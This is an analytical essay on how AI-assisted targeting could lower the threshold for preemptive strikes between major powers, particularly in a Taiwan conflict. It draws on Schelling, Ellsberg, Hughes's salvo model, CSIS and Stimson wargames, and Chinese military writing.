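# The pressure to strike first when AI finds the targets: the United States, China and Russia

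## What makes a side fire first, and what AI changes

A preemptive strike is an attack that one side makes because it believes the other is about to attack. Strategists have studied the pressure to launch such strikes since the 1950s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the subject for conventional missiles and ships as well, because the United States, China and Russia are all building software that picks likely targets out of satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals. If each side can find the other's missiles, ships, bases and command posts sooner, it will destroy more if it fires first and lose more if it waits.

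In a crisis, two opposing fleets might be a few hundred kilometres apart, each with enough anti-ship missiles to sink most of the other but neither knowing exactly where the other is. Both governments would rather not fight. But the first admiral to locate the other fleet precisely can fire first and sink ships that could otherwise fire back, and both admirals know this. A satellite pass that gives one of them a good position therefore puts pressure on that admiral to fire soon, because the position will be out of date within the hour and the other fleet may be getting one of its own.

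### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to checking whether the attack worked. American doctrine has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The official joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses this sequence, as does *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* from The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks. The wording goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then Chief of Staff of the US Air Force, who predicted in October 1996 that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on the Earth's surface. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the line became an unofficial Air Force slogan and that "engage" and "assess" were added later.

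| Step | In the fleet crisis | What software can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something that may be a warship | The search through images, radar and radio data |
| Fix | Analysts settle what it is and where it is | The comparison of several sensors' reports |
| Track | Sensors follow it as it moves | The handover from one sensor to the next |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon and check the rules; a commander decides | The pairing of weapons with targets, and the decision itself if the commander gives it up |
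| Engage | Missiles launch and fly | Very little, since flight time depends on speed and distance |
| Assess | Sensors check what the missiles hit | The comparison of images from before and after |

Most of the time AI saves comes before the decision to fire. Once software has cut the search for targets from hours to minutes, human approval is the slowest step left on the firing side. This creates a temptation to delegate, which here means letting a machine, or a lower commander relying on one, make a decision that a higher human authority used to make.

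Time pressure also depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners can schedule in advance, and dynamic targeting covers those identified too late for that. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners often have time to schedule an attack on a mobile target. The admiral whose information on a target's position is going stale does not have that time. Either kind of targeting can handle an AI-found target, meaning one that software picked out of sensor or intelligence data, whether or not a person then approved the attack.

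Human control over the chain comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot fire until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and may stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is on. If both sides leave the firing to machines, the result could in principle be a flash war, in which automated systems escalate against each other faster than people can intervene. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That commitment does not cover the anti-ship missiles in the fleet crisis.

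Keeping a person in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a journal article on AI and nuclear risk, cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and valid instruments. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and an officer with half a minute to approve a target would find it hard to resist.

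### Preemption, prevention and the ways a war widens

A government starts a preemptive war because it expects an attack within hours or days, whereas it starts a preventive war because it expects no attack soon but thinks it will be weaker in five or ten years and prefers to fight now. AI could strengthen either motive, but evidence that it strengthens one does not show that it strengthens the other.

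Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when both fear war. It depends on what a first strike can destroy. A counterforce attack targets the other side's weapons, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Effective counterforce weapons on one side weaken the other's second-strike capability. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, the researcher James Johnson doubts that AI alone would change the strategic balance. He expects it to matter mainly by strengthening existing counterforce weapons and leaving leaders less time to decide.

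A war can escalate deliberately, inadvertently or accidentally. Escalation is deliberate when, for example, an admiral sinks a destroyer to frighten the other fleet into leaving. It is inadvertent when a deliberate strike widens the war in a way the attacker did not intend. An admiral might destroy a coastal radar to protect the fleet and unintentionally threaten nuclear forces, because the radar also serves the other side's nuclear warning system. The shared radar is a case of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same bases, sensors or command links. Escalation is accidental when the triggering event is itself a mistake, such as a launch caused by a fault or a missile fired at a ferry that software had labelled a frigate. A faster kill chain could add to all three kinds of escalation. It makes a deliberate first salvo more rewarding and leaves less time to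 check what else a radar does or whether a target is labelled correctly.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the American think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) examined whether fear alone could make two governments that both prefer peace start shooting. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Each then has a reason to shoot in self-defence, which gives the other a stronger reason to do the same. The intuition is that each side's temptation to strike first, even if too small to cause an attack by itself, could grow through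 rounds of "he thinks we think he thinks".

Schelling then tested the intuition and found that it fails for calm players with good information. He gave each side a fixed and openly known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a misjudged interest or an accident. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. If the chance of a senseless attack is 20 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack, although both would do better under a binding agreement not to. As long as both sides are below 50 per cent, fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the existing risk. If even one side is above 50 per cent, war is certain, because the other must attack in self-defence and the first, foreseeing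 this, attacks too.

So the spiral needs something more, and Schelling found it in three places. Nerves are one. If fright makes each man likelier to shoot, and each can see the other's fright, the probabilities really do feed on each other. Divided governments can behave in much the same way, because a cabinet whose members differ over how much danger justifies an attack becomes likelier to vote for one as the danger grows. (Schelling notes elsewhere in the book that someone holding delegated authority will not necessarily reach the decision that a president and cabinet would have reached.)

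The third source, an imperfect warning system, is the most directly relevant to AI. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with a given system, reducing one error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it reacts, which raises the chance that it attacks because of a seagull. The other side then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. Both act rationally at every step, but they end up in more danger than if they had agreed to react more slowly. In target-recognition software, this trade-off is set by the level of confidence required to report a warship. Better software can reduce one error without increasing the other, but somebody still has to choose the setting, and a frightened navy will set it low. Schelling also saw that a treaty on such standards would be hard to enforce,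 because an inspector can count radars but cannot easily observe how long the other side will wait to be sure.

He also concluded that a weapon that can only hurt people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, gives its owner no reason to go first. The temptation to strike first comes from weapons built to seek out the enemy's missiles and bombers. Software that finds launchers and ships makes more weapons useful for that purpose, including missiles already in the arsenal.

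### The strike threshold

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, another RAND paper, Ellsberg (1960) reduced the problem to a single number, which he called the "critical risk". This is the strike threshold, the probability of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting.

Let P be the value that a government puts on peace, F the value of striking first, S the value of being struck first, and p the chance that the other side attacks. For the problem to be interesting, P must be better than F and F better than S. A government that waits gets S with probability p and P otherwise, so waiting is worth

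(1 − p)P + pS.

A government that strikes gets F. (This assumes that F is the same whether or not the other side was about to attack, which is a simplification.) Striking first looks better when F is larger than the value of waiting, and rearranging that gives

p > (P − F)/(P − S).

The numerator is what a side loses by starting a war that might never have come, and the denominator is what it loses by waiting and being wrong. The threshold falls when the numerator shrinks or the denominator grows, and better targeting on both sides does both. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism, with P set at 0 throughout.

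| Situation | F | S | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −40 | −100 | 0.40 |
| Only this side's targeting improves | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
| Only the opponent's targeting improves | −40 | −130 | 0.31 |
| Both sides' targeting improves | −20 | −130 | 0.15 |
| Forces survive so well that F = S | −100 | −100 | 1 |

At the start, a government would need to think an attack 40 per cent likely before striking. After both sides improve, about 15 per cent is enough. In the third row, a side that has bought nothing new still becomes quicker to fire, because the opponent's purchase has made waiting more dangerous. In the last row, striking first is no better than being struck first, so a government would wait even if it were certain of attack. Ellsberg thought that missile submarines and hardened or mobile missiles could bring nuclear forces close to that position. It is disputed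 whether AI-assisted search is now undoing this. For fleets and air bases, analysts estimate F and S with missile-exchange equations, which weigh salvos against defences.

Ellsberg's own example resembles the AI case. It was a proposal to put medium-range American missiles, unprotected and slow to launch, at fixed sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike more effective, which would raise F for the United States and lower S for the Soviet Union. Both thresholds would fall, so the additional weapons would make a Soviet attack more likely.

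The thresholds also affect p, the estimate of what the other side will do. Suppose that during a tense fortnight one government's estimate of the risk drifts evenly between 5 and 35 per cent as reports come in. With a threshold of 0.40 it never has a reason to strike, but with a threshold of 0.15 it has one for two thirds of the time. The opponent can work this out too, and has to raise its own estimate of being attacked, perhaps past its own threshold. The first government will then take that into account. Ellsberg warned that when the threshold is low, an attack can look rational even on the ambiguous signs that any warning system produces from time to time. He also suggested that the interaction between thresholds and Schelling's reciprocal fear matters most when both sides' thresholds are low. In the simplified arithmetic of the table, a steady and openly known risk of 20 per cent is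 harmless while the threshold is 0.40 but means war once it is 0.15, even between Schelling's calm players.

The formula leaves out a lot. Political aims enter only through P, the value of peace, which is not always the same. If waiting means losing an island or a limited war, P might be −20 instead of 0, and the threshold at the starting values drops from 0.40 to 0.25 without any change in weapons. The formula omits alliances, although a strike on one fleet may bring in a third country, or a third country may have caused the alarm. It also omits an admiral's other options, such as scattering the ships, pulling back or sending a message. No government knows F and S. Ellsberg called his framework at most a machine for asking useful questions, which seems about right.

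Ignorance of F may be the most serious gap, because AI could distort leaders' estimates of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that confidence in a new technology will at first exceed its performance, then lag behind it, and only later match it. In the first of those periods, a leader might believe F to be −20 when it is really −40, with S at −100. That leader would strike at a 20 per cent risk of attack, when the true threshold is 40 per cent. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares the present belief that AI favours the attacker with the belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery did. That earlier belief helped to hasten the war, in which those technologies turned out to favour the defender.

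### Two races

People use the phrase "AI race" for both the peacetime race to develop and adopt AI and the wartime race to fire first. The peacetime race runs over years and is about money, chips, models and procurement, while the wartime race runs over minutes or hours between two kill chains. AI Frontiers treats them as separate dangers. It describes leaders who think a loss in the peacetime race would be total and perhaps permanent. Germany's loss in the naval race before 1914 was only partial. It launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, but still went to war with a fleet that Britain had to respect.

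Fear of permanent inferiority is a motive for preventive war, or for fielding software before it works, but it is not a reason to strike immediately. The strike threshold belongs to the wartime race, and it depends less on who has the better models than on what a first salvo can reach. Two countries with excellent targeting software can have higher thresholds than two with mediocre software if the first pair's forces are hard to find and the second pair's aircraft are all parked in the open. Winning the peacetime race does not make the winner safe either, because the table shows that a lead on one side lowers the threshold on both.

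A military that has rushed AI software into service will enter a crisis with tools it has barely tested. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the danger is greatest when enthusiasm for AI is high enough for militaries to deploy it but the technology is still unreliable. Its main prediction is that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer such risks, while vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea or Pakistan will be more tempted to take them.

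### Reasons for doubt

Leaders rarely seem to start wars only because they fear a surprise attack. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, from a teaching site on formal models of conflict, gives the standard explanation: war is so costly that the advantage of going first seldom outweighs it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each will accept any deal that gives it at least 40, so any split from 40–60 to 60–40 is acceptable to both. If striking first adds five percentage points to the chance of winning, each side holds out for 45 and the range of possible deals halves. At ten points only an even split is left, and beyond that no deal is possible. An advantage that large should be unusual. Smaller advantages are still dangerous, because a narrower range makes it easier for bluffing or a misjudgement about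 resolve to wreck the negotiation. The argument therefore casts doubt on the idea of a war breaking out without an existing quarrel, but much less on the claim that AI makes an existing quarrel more dangerous.

The software might also fail in battle. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history of military automation, argues that commercial AI succeeds where data are plentiful, conditions repeat and institutions keep order, and that war lacks all three. It revives an objection by the computer scientist David Parnas to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas argued that fire-control software has to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. The article's joke that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be now looks too strong, since AI Frontiers describes American and Israeli forces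 using AI to sort targets for thousands of strikes on Iran in 2026. Parnas's point holds up better for a first salvo between major powers, where neither side has seen how the other will hide and deceive in wartime. The threshold depends on what the commander believes, so only a commander who took this point seriously would put a lower value on F and wait longer.

Better intelligence might also calm a crisis. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders regain some of the time lost to faster missiles and can use it to catch a false alarm. A fleet with earlier warning can scatter before the missiles arrive, which improves S. With F at −40, raising S from −100 to −60 increases the threshold from 0.40 to 0.67. Discussing President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for aerial inspection, Schelling made the related argument that a country that is not planning an attack has a strong interest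 in letting its opponent see that.

The same sensors affect both p and F. Satellite images that show the other fleet turning for home lower p, but they also give its position, which raises F. Johnson doubts that the calming effect will outweigh the rise in F. He argues that this would require equal access to the intelligence, shared confidence in its accuracy, and benign intentions on all sides. These conditions may be stricter than necessary, since a side with poor sensors still benefits if its better-informed opponent can see that no attack is coming and stays calm. But the side with poor sensors cannot check what its opponent has seen, and it knows that its own ships are easier to find than before.

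## The opening missile exchange in a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of some 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The strait between them is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and an invasion fleet would have to cross it under fire. If the United States intervened, it would rely mainly on warships in the western Pacific and aircraft from a few bases in Japan and on Guam. Nearly all of these forces, on both sides, would be within range of enemy missiles from the start.

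These targets are also worth much more before the first salvo than after it. Sinking a destroyer before it launches its missiles, or destroying a fighter on the ground, keeps it from contributing anything to the fight. A mobile launcher on the Chinese coast is a good target only until it fires, because after that its missiles are already on their way. Each side would therefore gain from shooting early. How much depends on the kind of target and how well the attacker knows where it is.

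### Hughes's salvo model

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and writer on naval tactics, reduced the problem for ships to one line of arithmetic. Older models treat a battle as steady attrition, in which each side wears the other down shot by shot, but missile fleets fight in pulses. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) gives the rule as Hughes's student Jeffrey Cares put it: take the attacker's pulse, subtract what the defender does to stop it, and compare the remainder with the number of hits the ships can take. As an equation,

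ships lost by B = (σ × a × A − d × B)/w

Here A and B are the numbers of ships on the two sides, and σ (sigma) is the share of A's fire that is well aimed because A's sensors found the targets. Each of A's ships can land a number of missiles, a, and d is the number each of B's ships can stop, while w is the number of hits needed to disable a ship. If the result is below zero, B loses nothing.

Suppose two sides, A and B, have ten ships each. Each ship can fire four accurate missiles and stop two incoming missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A can then fire 40 missiles, and B can stop 20 of them.

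| σ | Well-aimed missiles | Missiles that get past B's defences | Ships B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

While the well-aimed share of A's fire is below 0.5, better search gains A nothing, because B's defences stop every missile that arrives. Above 0.5, each additional ten percentage points disables two more ships. A modest improvement in search can therefore be enough to make a harmless salvo crippling.

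Suppose σ is 0.75 for both sides and A fires first. B's five surviving ships can send 20 missiles, 15 of them well aimed. A can stop 20, so it would lose nothing even if B's aim were perfect. If both sides fire together, each loses five ships. Firing first therefore saves the attacker five ships, which makes both sides more willing to strike.

AI-assisted search changes σ because it can find more of the fleet in satellite and radar data and keep each ship's position up to date until the missiles arrive. It doesn't change a or w, which depend on magazines and hulls. It doesn't change d either, unless the defenders use their own software to stop more missiles. If they raise d from two to three, B's losses at σ = 0.75 fall back to zero.

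In the model, a lead in search also does not always give the weaker side more reason to fire first. Suppose A's search value is 0.75 and B's is only 0.5. If B shoots first, A stops all 20 missiles and then disables five of B's ships, the same number it would have disabled if B had waited, so shooting first does not help B. The pressure to go first is strongest when both sides can find each other well enough to get missiles through the other's defenses.

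In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995), Hughes concluded that combat becomes unstable as fleets' combat power grows relative to their ability to survive, and that weak staying power is the likely root cause. By stable he meant that the stronger side keeps winning, which is narrower than crisis stability, but his remedy of building ships that can take more hits works for both. If each ship can take four hits instead of two, A's first salvo at 0.75 disables two or three ships instead of five, and the survivors can get a few missiles through in reply. Navies cannot make that change quickly because they would have to build different ships.

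The equation assumes that all ships are identical and that missiles are spread evenly among them, whereas a real salvo might waste ten missiles on one ship and miss the next. It also requires a value for σ, which neither admiral would know in a real crisis.

### Losses in the CSIS war game

The usual reference for possible losses in an opening exchange is a wargame that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in January 2023, before the current generation of AI targeting software. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports that CSIS simulated a Chinese amphibious invasion 24 times. Three runs used the same base case and 21 changed its assumptions, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. When a player fired a missile, the rules gave it a percentage chance of success based on operational and test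 data, so the outcome did not depend on a referee's opinion.

In the CSIS wargame, China's opening bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. The invasion still failed in most runs, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports average American and Japanese losses of 449 aircraft in the base case, 90 per cent of them on the ground or on a carrier's deck, and 646 in the more pessimistic runs. Mark Cancian, the project's lead author, told FlightGlobal that in most runs both forward-deployed aircraft carriers were out of action within the first week. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* lists Chinese losses of 52 major surface warships, 160 warplanes and 90 per cent of the amphibious fleet.

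The share of aircraft lost before take-off is the most informative of these figures because it shows that missiles fired at known locations did most of the damage to American air power, and air combat did little. But the game is much better evidence about vulnerability than about preemption. China opened the war with its bombardment, so the results help to estimate S, the value of being struck first, but not F for the United States. CSIS also did not set out to measure the effect of faster target search.

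Crisis deployments link the game to the pressure to fire first. In his slides for *What has the war in Ukraine told us about expeditionary warfare?*, Cancian advises against crisis deployments that create vulnerabilities. A carrier sent towards Taiwan to discourage an attack is also a valuable target, and the move puts it within range of more Chinese missiles. The deployment may make China less willing to start a war while giving it more to gain from the first salvo. The exposed missiles in Europe that worried Ellsberg posed a similar problem.

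China might begin with a blockade instead of a bombardment, as it did in another set of war games that CSIS published in 2025. A blockade can tighten over weeks, with fewer moments when one salvo would decide so much, although either side could still turn it into a missile exchange.

### Runways

Airfields cannot be hidden. *Cratering Effects* (2024), a study from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, estimated how long Chinese missiles could keep American aircraft on the ground by cratering runways and taxiways. A fighter needs an unbroken strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide, and a large aircraft such as a refuelling tanker needs one 7,000 feet long and 147 feet wide. The Marine Corps air station at Futenma, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, has one runway and one long parallel taxiway. A line of craters across the middle of each would stop fighters, but the taxiway is too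 narrow for tankers, so a single well-placed line across the runway would stop them.

The study's model starts with nearly simultaneous strikes on American runways in Japan, Guam and other Pacific islands. China fires enough missiles at each base to have at least a 90 per cent chance of closing it. American crews then need eight hours to repair a runway, and China hits it again as soon as they finish, until it runs out of missiles that can reach the base. The model uses random trials to account for missiles that fail, miss or are intercepted. The table gives the shortest closure times.

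| Bases | Closed to fighters | Closed to tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.7 days | 33.3 days |
| Guam and other Pacific islands | 1.7 days | 4 days |

American and Japanese interceptors run out within the first 24 hours. Many American fighters need tankers to reach the Taiwan Strait and return to their bases. When the modelled Chinese missiles were less reliable and less accurate, the shortest closure times fell by up to 40 per cent, but tankers in Japan were still grounded for about three weeks.

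AI hardly changes the first strike in this model, because Kadena Air Base is a fixed target whose location is public. The model assumes that Chinese intelligence and damage assessment are perfect, so it cannot show what China would gain from better search. AI could bring China's actual abilities closer to that assumption, for instance by detecting in satellite images that a repair crew has finished. It could also find aircraft that have moved. The US Air Force plans to spread its aircraft over many small airfields, a concept it calls Agile Combat Employment, so China would have to search for them.

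The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap*, a follow-up on Taiwan's own airfields, estimated how much different defences would help. With older short-range missiles alone, China could ground fighters at Taiwan's six main fighter bases for more than two weeks. Spreading aircraft over all the military airfields cut the closure to just over a week if China used only missiles, but to about 12 days if it also used long-range rocket artillery. Against both missiles and rockets, adding civilian airfields cut only one more day, and adding a very large stock of interceptors brought the closure down to eight days. Faster repair at all the airfields, without the extra interceptors, brought it down to three days. All the measures together cut it to 56 hours. Interceptors help so little partly because of their price. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs about $3.7 million, while some of the Chinese rockets it would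 have to stop cost between $100,000 and $600,000.

Repair crews are an underrated source of crisis stability. If they can reopen a base within hours, the attacker gains less by hitting it first and the defender loses less by waiting, however good the attacker's sensors are.

Researchers at the Stimson Center worry mainly that Chinese leaders could see a window of about 30 days without much American air power and decide that they can seize Taiwan quickly. This differs from preemption because China would start the war expecting to win, whether or not it feared an American attack. The two motives can still reinforce each other, since American commanders who know about the window have a reason to act before it opens.

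### Chinese doctrine on networks and AI

Chinese doctrine describes air war as a contest between systems. Fighters depend on tankers, radar aircraft, command posts and bases, and according to Stimson Center researchers, resistance is expected to collapse once the critical nodes stop working. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a text from China's National Defense University, holds that hitting parts of the enemy's combat system achieves the basic aims quickly and at fairly low cost. An older textbook, *The Science of Campaigns* (2006), recommends damaging airfields to keep the enemy's early-warning and main combat aircraft from taking off.

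Pentagon reports to Congress since 2022 have described a newer version, which Chinese officers call multi-domain precision warfare. It uses data networks and AI to quickly find weak points in the American military system, then combines forces from several services against them. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), adds that in 2024 China tested parts of its options for invading Taiwan, including strikes on sea and land targets and on US forces in the Pacific. The Chinese rocket force has also practised on targets in western China that resemble Kadena. These exercises show what China would do early in a war, but every military rehearses its opening moves, so they don't show that China would start a war out of fear.

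The salvo model helps explain why sensors and command links are attractive early targets. In the earlier example, each side has ten ships and a σ of 0.75. If A jams or destroys enough of B's sensors to lower B's σ to 0.5, B's missiles no longer get through, even though A has not sunk any of B's ships. B's commanders know they may lose track of A's fleet in the first minutes, which gives them a reason to fire while they can still locate it.

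The most recent survey of Chinese military writing on AI is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, along with public statements by senior officers. Many of the writers want AI in every part of the kill chain. Major General Zeng Haiqing writes of "instant kills". Officers of an air defence brigade facing Taiwan describe a system that publishes target lists in real time, compares the available weapons and assigns the strikes by itself. Other researchers work on using AI to recognise ships, identify the operating mode of enemy radars and steer drone swarms. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones.

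Most of this is still theoretical. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but they found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions, and no publicised results. They warn that journal articles may not reflect what units do. Chinese authors complain about scarce real-world data, especially for underwater sensing and complex air combat, and about officers who do not understand the tools. Some expect the enemy to feed the software fake signals, maps and videos. An officer who takes that warning seriously would hesitate to trust a target found by AI.

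Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese articles paid little attention to the risk that AI could cause escalation, and this omission may matter more than what the articles discuss. One group at the National University of Defense Technology did argue that autonomous weapons would lower an unnamed "hegemonic" country's threshold for using force abroad. That is close to the argument about first strikes, but the group applied it only to an opponent. The omission could reflect censorship or secrecy as easily as neglect. If it does reflect neglect, Chinese officers may be pursuing speed without considering how it will look to American commanders in Honolulu.

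Political control could slow the Chinese side down. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) describes a conflict between researchers who want lower commanders to decide more for themselves and leaders in Beijing who prefer central control. Those leaders might be tempted to bypass lower commanders and rely on a central software system. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens expects this to raise the risk of escalation because outsiders would not understand how the system reached its decisions or what data it used.

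### The American drone plan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Under this plan, large numbers of drones in the air, on the surface and under water would attack the invasion fleet for about a month while other American forces arrived. The Pentagon had announced a programme called Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The number ready for use in the strait is not public.

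Hughes's model supports buying ships in large numbers. In his example, a side with twice as many ships matches an opponent whose ships each have twice the striking power, defence and staying power. Drones take this reliance on numbers to an extreme. The Stimson Center also recommends large numbers of cheap, mobile craft that do not need runways, because China cannot ground them by cratering runways.

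The plan could make a crisis calmer. By Schelling's standard, weapons that cannot destroy the other side's striking force do not tempt their owner to strike first. Short-range drones that attack ships in the strait pose little threat to missile launchers inland, so the United States has little reason to use them before an invasion starts. It can wait until a fleet sails, and a fleet halfway across is far better evidence of an attack than a satellite photograph of busy ports.

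Logistics complicate this plan. Short-range drones have to be near the strait before the fighting starts, on Taiwan, on nearby islands or aboard ships, where the first Chinese salvo could target their storage sites. If aircraft have to deliver the drones from Japan or Guam, they depend on the same runways. American commanders would therefore want to move the drones forward during a crisis, when China might mistake the movement for preparation to attack. China can also copy the plan, and Wang and colleagues observe that it leads the world in producing cheap drones.

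Using large numbers of drones also pushes commanders to let software choose targets. No staff could approve each of thousands of attacks in a strait full of jamming, and a drone that loses its link to an operator must either abandon its attack or choose a target itself. A commander could set limits in advance, such as attacking only large ships inside a defined area after a certain hour. A person would then still decide whether to begin the attacks, but software would choose each ship. China would probably carry some of its troops on civilian ferries, which would look much the same as ferries carrying civilians.

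### Strikes on the Chinese mainland

The surest way to protect ships and runways from missiles is to destroy the launchers before they fire. For the United States, this means striking launchers in mainland China, as well as the radars and command posts that provide their targeting data. Because the launchers move, such a campaign depends far more on search than an attack on an air base does. Better AI would make the campaign look more feasible and so could increase the perceived value of striking first.

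The exchange would also be hard to keep conventional. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Software may recognise the launcher in an image, but the image does not show which warhead the missile carries. Nuclear and conventional forces may also share command links and bases. An American commander who attacks Chinese missile forces in order to reopen a runway in Okinawa could destroy part of China's nuclear force and inadvertently escalate the war.

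Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, examined how such a campaign would look from Beijing. She argued that if China lost missiles, submarines and communications together and could not tell where the campaign would stop, its leaders might fear that an attack on their nuclear forces was under way or about to follow. They might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, despite China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This could happen even if the United States did not come close to eliminating the Chinese arsenal. China has enlarged its nuclear force considerably since 2017, which should make small losses less frightening, but how well the force can hide from AI-assisted search is a separate question.

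In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) examined the problem for all three major powers, paying special attention to warning and communication systems. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack and also help defend against conventional missiles. Chinese commanders following their doctrine would want to disable those satellites early so that their missiles could reach the air bases. Washington could see that attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton also warned that a government losing such systems might feel it had to act quickly, while it could still limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war.

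Entanglement is thus a danger in both directions, and faster targeting makes it worse. Someone has to know that a particular radar also serves nuclear forces and take it off the target list. A specialist can check each entry when planners draw up the list over weeks, but when software refreshes it every few minutes, the check works only if the relevant facts are already in the database, and the opponent keeps many of them secret. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes a hypothetical crisis of this kind, in which software fuses satellite and radar data into an alert near a contested strait and political leaders get options for a preemptive strike within minutes, while the cause of the alert is still uncertain. The scenario is illustrative and does not test how leaders would respond.

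Nobody has observed this form of escalation in a war between nuclear powers, so Talmadge and Acton reason from what forces each side has, where it keeps them and what its military writers say. Leaders might absorb alarming losses without using nuclear weapons, or planners might forbid strikes on whole classes of targets. But a ban on striking mainland launchers would be a military disadvantage from the first day, because the launchers could keep firing on the runways.

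### Hiding from better search

The argument so far depends on σ rising, and it may not. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that air warfare is a continuing competition between hiders and finders, in which each improvement in search brings new ways to escape it. They found that drones in the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh remained vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and that their successes owed much to opponents' lack of capable defences. China and the United States both have capable defences, so the argument should apply even more strongly over Taiwan, although the study did not cover software that searches for ships and launchers.

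Suppose A's search has become perfect, so that σ is 1 and B would lose all ten ships. B can respond by putting out ten decoys that A's software cannot tell from ships. If A spreads its fire over all twenty objects, half the missiles are wasted, σ is back at 0.5 and B loses nothing. Five decoys would hold B's losses to three or four ships. Jamming can have a similar effect, and analysts may enter it in the equation as either a weaker attack or a stronger defence. *Distributed Maritime Operations*, published by the American naval forum CIMSEC, counts jamming, chaff and decoys as part of the defence, together with surface-to-air missiles.

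Missile stocks also limit how much better targeting can help. If A has to keep half of its missiles for later in the war, each ship can fire only two in the first salvo, and B's defences can stop them all even when A's search is perfect. The runway study shows the same limit on land. China can keep tankers off bases in Japan for a month but off Guam for only four days, largely because far fewer of its missiles can reach that far. Finding more targets than it has missiles for would not help China much.

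Dispersal is less reliable. If B splits its fleet into two groups and A finds only one of them, A can fire all 40 missiles at five ships that together can stop ten missiles, and B loses all five. The other five survive, but on these numbers they are too few to get a missile through A's defences. Ships in a scattered fleet are less able to protect one another.

Some military research already assumes that better search will lead to better hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), advises the US military to use AI for deception as well as for mass. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in a February 2026 study of Chinese procurement requests that the PLA wants AI for surveillance at sea and in space, and it recommends that the United States respond with deception and ways to defeat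 sensors. AI also helps the side that is hiding, for example by controlling a decoy so that it moves and transmits like a warship.

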